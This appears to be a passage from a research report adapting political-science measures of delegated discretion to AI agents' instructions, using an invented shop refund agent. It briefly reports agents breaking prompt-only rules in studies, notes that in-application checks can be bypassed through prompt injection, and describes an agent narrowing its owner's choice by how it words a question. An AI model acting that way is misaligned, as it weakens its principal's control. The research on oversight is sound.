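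Provisions 5 and 16 both require the agent to assess something, but only 16 is a grant of discretion, because the owner has not explained what makes a claim suspicious. Provision 5 concerns whether a plate is broken, which a photo can usually settle. Provisions 7, 14 and 16 are the most debatable of the eight grants, and a strict coder who rejected all three would get an r of 0.25.

### Checking that coders agree

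Because cases like these affect the result so much, two people should code the same texts without seeing each other's answers. Suppose both code the refund instructions and agree on 18 of the 20 provisions. The first coder marks provision 16 as a grant, while the second sees only a duty to refer claims to the owner. Only the second marks provision 12 as a grant, reasoning that replies after one hour and after 23 hours both comply. Each coder finds eight grants and reports an r of 0.40, so the disagreement doesn't show in the totals.

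They agree 90% of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure in content analysis, corrects for this:

α = 1 - (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is 2/20, or 0.10. The expected disagreement is calculated from the pool of all 40 answers, of which 16 are "yes" and 24 are "no." Two answers drawn at random from this pool would differ with a probability of (2 × 16 × 24) ÷ (40 × 39), or about 0.492. Alpha is then 1 - 0.10/0.492, or about 0.797. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff advised researchers to look for at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.800, so the two coders just miss the higher standard.

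Correcting for chance matters most when grants of discretion are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which two graders agree on 90% of items and each passes 90% of them. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two coders, is only about 0.44. Two coders who marked almost every line of a strict configuration file as "no" would also agree often by chance.

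In studies of configuration files, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues report 80.3% raw agreement on topics, not corrected for chance. Shanto and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 for topics and 0.85 for whether two sections give equivalent guidance. Nobody seems to have tested how well people agree on where AI instructions grant a choice.

Twenty provisions are too few for a firm estimate, since a third disagreement would lower the refund coders' alpha to about 0.70. It is better to calculate alpha across many texts before the coders discuss their answers. The disputed cases can then be settled and each decision added to the coding rules. Provision 16 stays a grant because the agent decides what looks suspicious. Provision 12 is still not a grant because it only sets a deadline, and the agent's freedom to choose which claims to answer first comes from provision 19.

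## Coding the constraints placed on an agent

Eight of the refund agent's 20 provisions grant a choice, which gives a delegation ratio of 0.40. To turn that ratio into a discretion score, a coder has to identify the constraints. Epstein and O'Halloran's checklist has 14 types, all based on how Congress constrains agencies. Most have a counterpart in instructions to AI agents, but two fit poorly, and the list lacks some restrictions that are common for AI agents.

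### Translating the fourteen types

Nobody seems to have published a version of the list for AI agents, so the translations in this table are adaptations. The examples are rules the shop owner has written or might write.

| Statutory type | Counterpart for an AI agent | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | A set procedure for reaching decisions | Ask for a photo of any item that a customer reports as broken |
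| Reporting requirements | Logs, summaries and explanations | Log every payment |
| Time limits | Access that expires | You may refund holiday orders until January 31 |
| Spending limits | Caps on money, computing time or the number of actions | Stop once the day's refunds reach $500 |
| Exemptions | Files, accounts, goods or customers the agent may not touch | Never refund a gift card |
| Appointment power limits | Limits on which models or helper agents the agent may choose | Use only the shop's own translation agent |
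| Consultation requirements | A duty to seek advice before acting, without having to follow it | Ask the potter before you refuse a claim about cracked glaze |
| Appeals procedures | A way for people the agent has harmed to reach a human | Tell customers you refuse that they can write to me |
| Compensations | Translates badly | None |
| Legislative veto | A delay in which the principal can cancel an action | Wait an hour before each payment so that I can stop it |
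| Legislative action required | Approval by the principal, who is often the agent's user | Send any claim over $100 to me and wait |
| Public hearings | Translates badly | None |
| Executive action required | Approval by another person or an automated checker | Get the bookkeeper's approval for refunds on wholesale orders |
| Direct oversight | Review of the agent's work by an outsider | An accountant will check 20 of your refunds each month |

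A coder can classify a required approval as legislative or executive action by checking whether the approver wrote the text. Congress writes statutes, so its approval counts as legislative action. A programmer's approval does too if her configuration file tells a coding agent to wait for it. The refund desk agent's user is a customer who had no part in writing its instructions, so a rule that the customer must agree before receiving store credit would count as executive action.

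A time limit is a point at which the agent's authority expires. "Reply to every claim within 24 hours" sets a deadline but doesn't end the agent's authority, so it counts as part of a set procedure. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes an authorization system that could give an agent access for one hour and refuse its requests afterward, which is a time limit in the statutory sense. The system can also require several people to approve a grant, such as two managers out of three. A coder would still record this as one type of constraint, although two approvals are harder to get than one.

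Public hearings let the people a rule will bind speak before an agency adopts it. The refund agent decides one claim at a time, and the customer has already made her case by filing the claim. A hearing might make sense for an agent that drafted a city's parking rules, but few instructions would mention one. Compensations are concessions to groups that a law would hurt, and they can help a bill win votes, which the shop owner doesn't need. She might give customers who ordered before a policy change an extra 30 days to return things, but the agent would apply this as another fixed rule.

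Leaving these two types on the list limits k to 12/14, or 0.86. An agent whose instructions contain all of the other 12 types still keeps a seventh of whatever the text delegates.

### Restrictions the list lacks

An AI agent can often hand part of its work to other agents, which may hand it on again. Ibrahim and Li's scheme can limit how many times this happens. An agent with a limit of zero must do everything itself, while one with a limit of one can use a helper that cannot recruit another. The closest statutory constraint is the appointment limit, but it restricts who gets a post, not how many times authority can be passed on.

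Other restrictions depend on the circumstances. In another of their examples, an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only when it is operating inside the company's network. The list also has no category for outright bans on an action, such as "never run npm publish," a command that releases software to the public. Provisions 8 and 15 of the refund instructions likewise ban sending money to a different card and sharing customers' details. The rule that each base closure had to pay for itself within six years exposed a similar gap in the statutory list.

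Scholars who study the European Union have already adapted the list and use 12 types of constraint, according to *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023). This version leaves out appointment limits, compensations and direct oversight. It also separates laws under which another body must act from laws under which it may. That distinction would be useful for agents, since many products let anyone watching press a stop button.

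A list made for agents might drop public hearings and compensations and add three types of constraint, bringing the total to 15: forbidden actions, limits on passing work to other agents, and conditions on where or when the agent may operate. Researchers would have to settle the list before coding and keep it the same from year to year, since k depends on the list's length.

### The refund agent's constraints

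On the original list, the shop owner's instructions contain nine constraints of five types.

| Type | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Legislative action required | 2 (send claims over $100 to the owner and wait) |
| Spending limits | 11 (discounts of up to 10%), 20 (stop at $500 a day) |
| Reporting requirements | 3 (log payments), 16 (explain why a claim looks suspicious), 18 (weekly summary) |
| Exemptions | 10 (no refunds on gift cards) |
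| Rulemaking requirements | 6 (ask for a photo), 12 (reply within 24 hours) |

Several of these decisions could have gone another way. The $100 ceiling appears in provisions 1 and 2 but counts once because it is a single rule. Provision 13, on writing in the customer's language, affects only the wording of messages. Wording is too minor to count under the coding rule for grants, and it makes sense to treat constraints the same way.

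Provisions 5 and 17 are harder to code. They require the agent to refund broken items in full and specify who pays return postage. Here they count as decisions the owner has already made, so they lower the score by adding to the provisions that grant the agent no authority. Coders of European laws might count them as constraints instead, since they have classified detailed rules, such as the hours of training a nurse needs, as rulemaking requirements. That would bring the total to 11 constraints but leave the number of types at five.

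With five of the 14 types present, k is 5/14, or 0.36, and the discretion index is

d = 0.40 × (1 - 5/14) = 0.40 × 9/14 = 0.26

The invented Workplace Solvents Act has the same score because it has the same r and k. The equal scores don't mean that the refund agent has as much power as the Secretary of Labor. On the 15-type list for agents, the two bans in provisions 8 and 15 would add a sixth type, so d would be 0.40 × 9/15, or 0.24.

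### Counting types or counting constraints

The refund instructions contain three reporting duties, but k would be the same if they contained one or ten. Scholars of the US Congress have criticized Epstein and O'Halloran's measure for this, and Franchino and colleagues examine the problem in detail. They compare the constraint variation ratio, k, with the constraint frequency ratio, f, which is the number of constraints in a text divided by the number of provisions.

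They attribute the two ratios to different ideas of how a legislature constrains an agency. In the "toolbox" perspective, lawmakers have a fixed set of tools, and a tool they use anywhere in a law restricts the agency throughout it. In the "design" perspective, lawmakers attach as many constraints as they like to particular powers, so repeating a constraint adds to their control.

An early European regulation on transport charges illustrates the difference. It let the European Commission, the EU's executive body, postpone a paperwork deadline after consulting the Council, where the member governments sit. It also let the Commission penalize carriers after consulting the member states concerned. Deleting the second duty to consult would have left the Commission freer to impose penalties but would not have changed k, because the first duty already accounts for that type of constraint.

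To see how often the choice matters, the researchers calculated both ratios for major EU laws in two existing datasets, one of 158 laws from 1958 to 1993 and one of 276 laws from 1985 to 2016. They scored the constraints on the Commission and on national authorities separately, because either may carry out an EU law.

| | Commission | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between k and f | 0.70 | 0.44 |
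| Laws where k and f are equal | 41% | 16% |
| Laws where k is higher | 56% | 67% |
| Laws where f is higher | 3% | 17% |

The ratios are clearly related, but for national authorities they often rank laws differently. The correlations are 0.83 for the Commission and 0.55 for national authorities in the older dataset, and they fall to 0.57 and 0.38 in the newer one. Many of the laws with equal ratios probably place no constraints on the Commission, since other exact matches would be rare.

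Length explains much of the disagreement. A 2013 directive on banking has 551 provisions but constrains national authorities only 22 times, so f is 0.04. Those 22 constraints include seven of the 12 types, so k is 0.58, the highest value in the data. Two much shorter directives on nurses and midwives set out detailed training standards, all of one type, so k is only 0.08, while f is between 0.36 and 0.38.

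Franchino and colleagues prefer frequency (f) to the variation ratio (k). A long law is likely to include more types of constraint simply because it has more provisions, and each new type raises k by a twelfth whether the law has 20 provisions or 500. The variation ratio can take only 13 values, and only eight of them occur in the data. Coding mistakes also tend to affect f less: wrongly recording a new type adds 0.08 to k, whereas one mistaken constraint in a law with 100 provisions adds 0.01 to f.

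The choice could affect what scholars conclude about who holds power. Migliorati (2020), in *Where does implementation lie?*, weighted delegating provisions by the variation ratio and found that EU laws give national authorities about twice as much discretion as the Commission. The later article, which she coauthored, warns that k may understate how tightly some laws bind national authorities. But k probably overstates constraint in many longer laws, so it is hard to guess how much using f instead would change her result.

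### Scoring the refund agent both ways

Franchino and colleagues compare the two ratios but don't build a discretion score from f. The simplest way to build one is to replace k with f in Epstein and O'Halloran's formula, which gives r(1 - f). This formula is this report's own adaptation, and nobody has validated it.

The refund agent has nine constraints in 20 provisions, so f is 0.45:

r(1 - f) = 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22

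This is a little lower than the 0.26 from the original formula. The difference grows if the owner tightens her control. Suppose she extends her approval rule to late returns, replacements and problems with the courier by adding "with my approval" to provisions 4, 9 and 14. The agent still chooses what to propose, so these provisions remain grants and r stays at 0.40. The types haven't changed either, so the original score stays at 0.26. But there are now 12 constraints, which raises f to 0.60 and lowers the second score to 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.16.

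| Version of the instructions | r | d = r(1 - k) | r(1 - f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Approval added to three more powers | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The agent has lost discretion, but only the frequency score reflects this. If the owner had written the same rules as three new provisions, both scores would have fallen, to 0.22 and 0.17. The score d would have fallen only because the text was longer.

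The formula should count provisions that contain at least one constraint rather than individual constraints. A single provision can contain several constraints, so a short, strict text might have more constraints than provisions, which would make f exceed 1 and the score negative. For the refund agent, both methods of counting give the same answer.

### What can be said for variation

The case for frequency is weaker for AI agents than for EU laws, partly because agents' instructions can be much shorter. In the European data, 92% of laws have more than 12 provisions, so one extra constraint usually changes f less than one extra type changes k. In a system prompt with ten provisions, one extra constraint changes f by 0.10, while one extra type changes k by only 0.07. Many coding mistakes also leave k unchanged. A coder who overlooks the weekly summary in the refund instructions will get f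 wrong but still record the reporting type, because the payment log also belongs to it.

Repetition is a bigger problem, because people who write instructions for AI models often repeat a warning to make sure the model follows it. If the shop owner wrote "never refund a gift card" at the top and again at the bottom, f would count her emphasis as additional control. Coders can avoid this by counting identical rules once, but they must then decide whether "gift cards are final sale" is the same rule. These decisions don't affect the variation ratio.

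Frequency also depends on how a writer phrases a restriction, because one sweeping rule counts for less than a list of narrow ones. Suppose the owner replaced her $100 rule with one line requiring her approval for every decision the agent makes. This would remove far more discretion than adding approval to three powers did, but there would still be nine constraints of five types, and the scores would go back to 0.26 and 0.22.

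Franchino and colleagues discuss Gastinger and Heldt's distinction between "universal" and "specific" constraints, which would help in coding the constraints on an agent. A universal constraint, such as the 2020 expiry date of an EU regulation on development aid, affects everything a law delegates. A specific constraint applies to particular powers. For example, the same regulation let the European Parliament and the Council revoke the Commission's authority in four areas. The Commission would have had more freedom if they could have revoked it in only two.

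Coders could apply this to agents by recording which grants each constraint covers. The owner's original approval rule covers one of the agent's eight grants, the version with three additions covers four, and the sweeping version covers all eight. These counts rank the three versions correctly, which neither score does. The extra work is manageable for 20 provisions but would be heavy for a configuration file with several hundred.

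On balance, d is better for comparing texts by many authors because it is less sensitive to repetition and style. The frequency score is more useful for tracking one text over time, because an owner who tightens her instructions will often repeat a kind of constraint she has already used. Publishing r, k, f and the number of provisions lets others calculate either score.

### Whether to weight the constraints

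Both scores count an approval rule and a logging rule equally, although approval restricts the agent more. Weights could reflect this difference. Suppose a second shop's instructions have the same r of 0.40 and the same number of constraint types, but its agent must consult the owner where the first shop's agent needs her approval. Without weights, both agents score 0.26. If the two approval types each count three times as much as each of the other 12, the weights add up to 18. The first agent then scores 0.40 × 11/18, or 0.24, and the second scores 0.40 × 13/18, or 0.29. If approval counts ten times as much, the scores are 0.23 and 0.34. The second agent has more discretion under either set of weights, but a coder can't determine from the texts whether the gap should be 0.05 or 0.11.

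Franchino and colleagues find weights appealing but "far from straightforward in practice," and they see no sign that wrong weights would harm one ratio more than the other. They mention an index of the Commission's discretion in foreign relations that weights indicators by how often they appear. Anyone can apply this rule, but how often a constraint appears is a poor guide to its force. For example, public hearings and approval by Congress would receive the same weight because each appears in 12% of the laws in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample.

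Evidence about what each constraint does would be a better justification. Researchers could count how many of the agent's proposed refunds the owner rejects and how often a log entry leads her to intervene. But those numbers depend on how carefully she reads the proposals and the log. A score that used them would reflect her habits as well as the text, so it would not clearly separate designed discretion from actual discretion.

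Until someone has evidence for a set of weights, it is simpler to keep the main score unweighted and report separately how many constraints can stop an action before it takes effect. For the refund instructions, this count includes the approval rule, the daily cap, the discount limit and the gift card ban, but not the log or the weekly summary. Readers can then see that the second shop's agent is under looser control without having to accept anyone's view of how much looser.

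### Rules in writing and rules in software

A statute binds an agency because courts and officials enforce it, but an instruction to an AI agent may depend only on the model's tendency to follow instructions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), boundaries written in a CLAUDE.md file are easy to create but leave enforcement to the model itself. Software can enforce other boundaries by blocking an action even if the model attempts it.

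A rule's wording often doesn't reveal which kind of constraint it is. Yan's examples are two rules for the coding agent Claude Code, "do not run rails credentials" and "never commit secrets or tokens." A built-in setting can enforce the first because it names an exact command. No built-in setting can enforce the second, because that would require reading the content of each change and recognizing a secret. Yan calls the file containing the rules a "write-only channel" because the developer who writes a rule gets no feedback on whether anything will enforce it.

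Yan found a matching built-in control for only a small fraction of security rules, but developers could enforce many more by writing some code. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the rules in three tests of agents built for particular jobs, including airline customer service. They judged that ordinary software could enforce 74% of the rules, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. The two findings differ in large part because Yan accepted only settings that Claude Code already offers and that cover the whole rule, including its conditions and who must approve, while Hong and colleagues also counted checks that a developer could add to the agent's tools.

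The refund desk resembles their cases, one of which is a rule that refunds above $50 need approval. A payment tool can easily enforce that rule by comparing the amount with the limit. Provision 16 would be much harder to enforce this way, because the software would need criteria for what makes a claim suspicious.

Enforcement considerably changes what agents do. Hong and colleagues found that when the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents violated the enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Software checks eliminated a large class of these violations without reducing how many tasks the agents completed. Better models also help. In the airline test's benchmark, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, and today's models may do better still.

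*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a rules file on commercial coding agents and concluded that it worked as advice. This is weaker evidence because the agents rarely tried to cross the boundaries and there were only 15 runs per boundary. An error in the test script also prevented the author from measuring what would have happened if no software had blocked the agents.

A written rule should still count fully as a constraint when measuring designed discretion, because an agent that breaks it gains no authority. But a principal who wants to know how much she relies on the model to follow written rules needs a second figure that counts only enforced constraints. Suppose the shop's payment software enforces the approval rule, the daily cap and the gift card ban, while the other six constraints exist only in writing. The enforced constraints cover three types, so d rises from 0.26 to 0.40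 × 11/14, or 0.31. The frequency score rises more, from 0.22 to 0.34, because six of the nine constraints drop out.

Coders should also check that the software enforces the same rule as the text. The owner could stop her agent from sharing one customer's details with another by blocking all its outgoing messages, but then it couldn't negotiate with the courier, which provision 14 allows. Yan doesn't count a control as a match if it would also block many safe actions. A control can also be too weak. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* rates checks inside the agent's own application as the easiest to bypass, since they can be defeated by a bug or by a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads. Coders should therefore record where each check runs as well as whether there is one.

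## Estimating the discretion left by what instructions do not say

Suppose the shop owner deletes 19 of her 20 provisions and keeps only "If an item arrives broken, refund the full price." That provision grants no choice, so the agent's discretion index is 0, the same as for a tax law that leaves officials nothing to decide. If she had kept only "Deal with refund claims," that provision would be a grant without constraints, and the index would be 1, its maximum. Yet the two instructions leave nearly the same decisions open, since neither tells the agent what to do about late returns, gift cards or a $900 claim.

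Longer texts have the same problem. If the owner deletes provision 4, which tells the agent to use its judgment on late returns, d falls from 0.26 to 0.24, but the agent must still decide whether to refund customers who return things late. If she deletes provision 5, on broken items, d rises only to 0.27, although the agent must now decide every such claim for itself. A decision the owner never mentions adds nothing to the count of grants or provisions.

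### Whether silence is a grant

American courts have disagreed over whether a gap in a statute gives the agency a choice. Under the US Supreme Court's *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a statute that was silent or ambiguous on the point at issue. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution, but Congress had not settled whether a source was a whole plant or each machine in it. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a factory could replace a machine without meeting the permit conditions if its total emissions did not rise. The Court held that it made no difference whether Congress had wanted the agency to decide, had never considered the question, or had lacked the votes to settle it.

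The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It reasoned that many ambiguities, perhaps most, may be unintentional, so judges should not presume that each one delegates a decision to the agency. Judges must find the best reading of the statute themselves. That reading may still be that Congress gave the agency discretion, either expressly or through words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable." *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) notes that such a delegation need not be explicit.

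A coder who followed *Chevron* would treat every gap in an AI agent's instructions as discretion, while one who followed *Loper Bright* would do so only if the text as a whole gave the agent the choice. The second approach fits the definition of discretion better, because an agent can exceed its authority without breaking any written instruction. But the refund agent has no court to consult and must do something with the claim, so it makes the choice whether or not the owner meant it to. The safest course is to report decisions left open by gaps in the instructions separately from those the owner grants.

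### Underspecification and ambiguity

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, call a request underspecified when it and its context do not determine which actions the user wants. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to "handle" a request without explaining how. The agent pays some overdue tickets, though it could also have rejected the request or asked what to do.

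Ambiguity, by contrast, is a property of the wording. The sentence "Our return window is 30 days" is ambiguous because the 30 days could start with the order or the delivery. If a customer returns a bowl ten days after ordering it, the return is within the window either way, so the ambiguity doesn't matter. "Refund Mrs. Lee's order" has only one meaning, but it is underspecified if Mrs. Lee has placed two orders. A coder therefore needs to know both what the owner wrote and what the agent can look up, such as the shop's order records.

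### Missing goals, context and constraints

The owner might leave out the goal (what counts as a finished claim), the context (which records to use) or a constraint (which refunds are off limits). In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in each case. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions on a directory. One version had full instructions. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

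A run counted as complete if the agent did the work, and as compliant if it kept to every constraint in the full instructions, including any the researchers had removed.

| Version of the instructions | Runs completed | Runs compliant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
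| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When goals or context were unclear, the main effect was that agents left work unfinished. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 percentage points but compliance by 73.0, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every finished run broke a constraint the agent had not seen.

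This doesn't mean that the agents were disobedient, because the relevant rules had been deleted from their instructions. The size of the drop also depends on the test, because Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents tools that the full instructions would have prohibited. Still, the result suggests that principals are least likely to notice a missing prohibition. An owner who forgets to state the goal will see unfinished claims, but forgetting to rule out gift cards leaves no such sign because the agent still deals with every claim.

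### Listing the decisions a task requires

To measure what the instructions leave out, a coder can start by listing the decisions that the task requires. The coder then checks whether the instructions settle each decision, expressly grant it to the agent or don't mention it. The share of decisions left open is the number granted or unmentioned divided by the total number listed. This measure is an adaptation that nobody appears to have tested on AI agents.

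The table applies it to ten decisions at the refund desk.

| Decision | Only the rule on broken items | All 20 provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to refund a broken item | Settled | Settled (5) |
| Whether to ask for a photo of the damage | Unmentioned | Settled (6) |
| Whether to refund a gift card | Unmentioned | Settled (10) |
| Who pays return postage | Unmentioned | Settled (17) |
| What to do with a claim over $100 | Unmentioned | Settled (2) |
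| Whether to accept a late return | Unmentioned | Granted (4) |
| Whether to pay in cash or store credit | Unmentioned | Granted (7) |
| Which claims to handle first | Unmentioned | Granted (19) |
| How to pay if the customer's card has expired | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| Whether to keep customers' photos afterward | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |

The single rule leaves nine of the ten decisions open, a share of 0.9, although its discretion index is 0. The full instructions leave five open, a share of 0.5, of which three are grants and two are gaps. For the expired card, provision 8 rules out paying to a different card, but the agent still has to find another way to pay.

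The method's weakness is that whoever writes the list can change the result. Splitting "whether to accept a late return" into separate decisions for plates, bowls and vases would raise the open share under the full instructions from 5/10 to 7/12. Researchers should fix the list before they read any instructions and use the same one for every refund desk they compare.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a precedent for drawing up such a list. The researchers collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and describing products for sale. A language model extracted some requirements from published prompts, derived others from hypothetical failures, and drew more from the mistakes of smaller models. Three people then reviewed the candidates, and the researchers kept each one that at least one reviewer thought important.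 They acknowledge that no task has a single correct list, since developers have different priorities. Studying mistakes is especially useful because it can reveal decisions that neither the owner nor the coder thought of.

### Measuring how much the outcomes vary

A second approach is to give the agent the same task many times and see how much the results differ. Suppose a customer returns a $60 vase six days late. A researcher runs the claim ten times in a test copy of the shop, and the agent pays in full five times, pays part three times and refuses twice. *Entropy*, a standard measure of unpredictability, summarizes the spread in one number:

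H = -Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that end in outcome i, and the result is in bits. For the 5-3-2 split,

H = 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits

An even split among three outcomes would give the maximum entropy, 1.58 bits. If the agent refused all ten times, the entropy would be 0.

The researcher has to decide which results count as the same outcome. If two of the three partial payments were $30 and one was $45, treating the two amounts as different outcomes would raise the entropy to 1.76 bits. The rule for identifying grants also works here, so two results are different outcomes if the principal, or someone affected, would care about the difference.

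Measuring discretion by entropy requires no list and no judgment about what the owner meant. However, *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that unclear instructions often do not lead a model to produce different programs. Several methods for writing software with AI assume that they do, and the entropy measure relies on a similar assumption.

One study used 378 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark, in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote ten programs for each description. The researchers ran the programs on the same test inputs and treated two as equivalent if their outputs always matched. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs were equivalent for 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks. When the models wrote 25 programs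 per task, all 25 were still equivalent for 23.8% to 61.6% of the tasks.

One task in the original benchmark is to find the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The description doesn't specify how to compare them. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests show that the developer wanted the largest whole number. Because Claude's choice didn't vary, the entropy is 0, even though the description left that choice open and Claude got it wrong.

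The principal may therefore have granted discretion even when the entropy is 0. If the refund agent refuses the late vase ten times out of ten, provision 4 still lets it pay. A judge who always gives the maximum sentence has as much discretion as one who varies the sentence. From an entropy of 0, the owner does learn that she can predict the agent's choice, and that something other than her instructions, probably the model's training, determines it. Entropy can also be high where there is no discretion, because an agent that follows a strict rule only half the time produces varied outcomes.

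Ten runs are also too few to show that an agent always does the same thing. By the formula that Richter and Papadakis use, if ten runs give identical results, the probability that the next run will differ could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 identical runs to bring that upper limit below 1%. The result also depends on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. A researcher could raise the entropy of the vase claim by turning up the temperature, without changing the owner's instructions.

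For these reasons, entropy works better as a supplement to the list of decisions than as a substitute. The list shows which decisions the instructions leave open, and repeated runs show how predictably the agent makes them. If the list marks a decision as settled but the outcomes vary across runs, either the agent is breaking a rule or the coder has misread one.

### When instructions conflict

Instructions can also leave a decision open when they conflict. Suppose the owner adds two general aims, "keep customers happy" and "keep refund costs down." These aims conflict over the late vase, so the agent has to decide which matters more.

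Buyl and colleagues developed measures for this kind of choice in their study of annotators who compare AI responses. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the response pairs they studied. They count these conflicts separately from pairs on which no principle favors either response. A coder could likewise mark each open decision in a list as a conflict or a gap.

The researchers measure *discretion arbitrariness*, which is how often an annotator goes against a consensus of the principles. They also measure *principle supremacy*, which is how often decisions favor one principle over another when the two conflict. If the refund agent pays 14 of 20 late claims on which the owner's two aims conflict, the supremacy of happy customers over low costs is 0.70. From many such comparisons, they calculate a *principle priority* for each principle, much as chess ratings are calculated from game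 results.

*Discretion discrepancy* then compares two annotators by the share of principle pairs they rank in opposite order. It is 0% if their rankings match and 100% if one is the reverse of the other. In the first dataset, the discrepancy with human annotators was 35.1% for GPT-4o and 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3. It was 14.3% and 20.5% for two models that the researchers had trained to predict the human choices.

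GPT-4o also judged which response each principle favored, so its mistakes affect all these figures. For instance, it almost never went against the consensus, but that consensus was based on its own judgments. Discretion discrepancy would still be useful to the shop owner if she changed models, because it could show that the new model ranks her aims differently under the same instructions.

### Whether custom narrows an open instruction

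If every competent shopkeeper would decide a question the same way, custom has arguably settled it, even when the instructions don't mention it. A human assistant told to "deal with refund claims" would not pay $5,000 for a $40 plate, and it would be odd to count the lack of a written rule against this as discretion. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Loper Bright*, quoting an earlier case's remark that some things "go without saying" in legislation as in everyday life.

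AI models fill in some of what people leave out. Yang and colleagues wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, then checked how often three models met the other 10. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning travelers about the weather. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

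But a model's habits are less stable than the customs of a trade, which change slowly. The models' handling of unstated requirements varied with the rest of the prompt and with each new version. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. In AM-Bench, agents regularly crossed limits that were missing from their instructions, which is another reason for caution. But some of those limits were specific to the task, and a careful person might not have guessed them either.

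Coders should therefore look for custom among people, not in the model's output. They could ask several experienced shopkeepers, separately, how they would handle each decision that the instructions don't mention. If the answers match, custom settles the decision. With all 20 provisions in force, the refund agent's open share is 0.5 if custom settles neither gap and 0.3 if it settles both. Publishing both figures shows readers how much the score depends on assumptions about custom.

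The owner could avoid the question by writing down every custom, but models tend to follow each instruction less reliably as the list grows. She might do better to write down only the customs that matter most to her and that the model doesn't already follow.

### Whether a question hands the choice back

An agent that asks the owner about the expired card and waits for her answer returns that decision to her, but it can do so only if it notices that there is something to decide. Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its sample programs behaved differently, and another model answered as the user. On the ambiguous tasks, its success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, well below the 75.8% it achieved with the original descriptions. In 23.0% of the tasks, all its programs had the same mistake, so it never asked. When it did ask, the question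 could concern only differences among its programs. For example, if two wrong programs treated an empty list differently, it would ask about empty lists.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much asking questions could help agents in AM-Bench. Where an agent had asked for information or permission, they replaced the run's result with the result from the same task under full instructions. This assumes that the user's answer supplies everything that was missing. When the goal was missing, the share of runs that were both complete and compliant rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, it rose only from 0.0% to 3.2%, largely because agents seldom asked.

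The timing of the answer matters too. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same information either all at once or one piece per message. Average performance was 90% with complete instructions and 65% when the details arrived gradually. The models made assumptions about missing details, attempted an answer too soon and then relied on it even after new details arrived. These models are now old, but the risk applies to any agent that begins work before it asks. If the refund agent tells a customer that her claim will fail before the owner answers, the owner no longer has the whole choice.

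An agent can also keep part of the choice by how it words a question. "Should I refuse the vase or pay half?" leaves out a full refund, and a busy owner may pick one of the two. So a coder should treat a decision as the owner's only if the instructions require the agent to ask about it and wait for an answer, as provision 2 does for claims over $100. An instruction such as "ask me if you are unsure" is not enough, because the agent still decides when it is unsure.

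## Using the length of instructions as a shortcut

Coding provisions and listing open decisions by hand is too slow to do for ten thousand refund desks. Political scientists face the same problem with statutes, and many count words instead. According to Lauterbach (2021), length is the most common proxy for a law's content in research on delegation, partly because researchers can apply it broadly.

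### The argument from statutes

A legislature can tell an agency to do something about children's health in one sentence, but it needs many more to settle who gets coverage, how families enroll and which procedures the agency must follow. So among laws on the same subject, a longer one usually leaves the agency less choice. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Laws, Institutions, and Policymaking Processes*, contrast two state laws that set up managed care, in which health plans oversee the services patients receive. Idaho's law is short and vague, while Texas's is longer and more specific.

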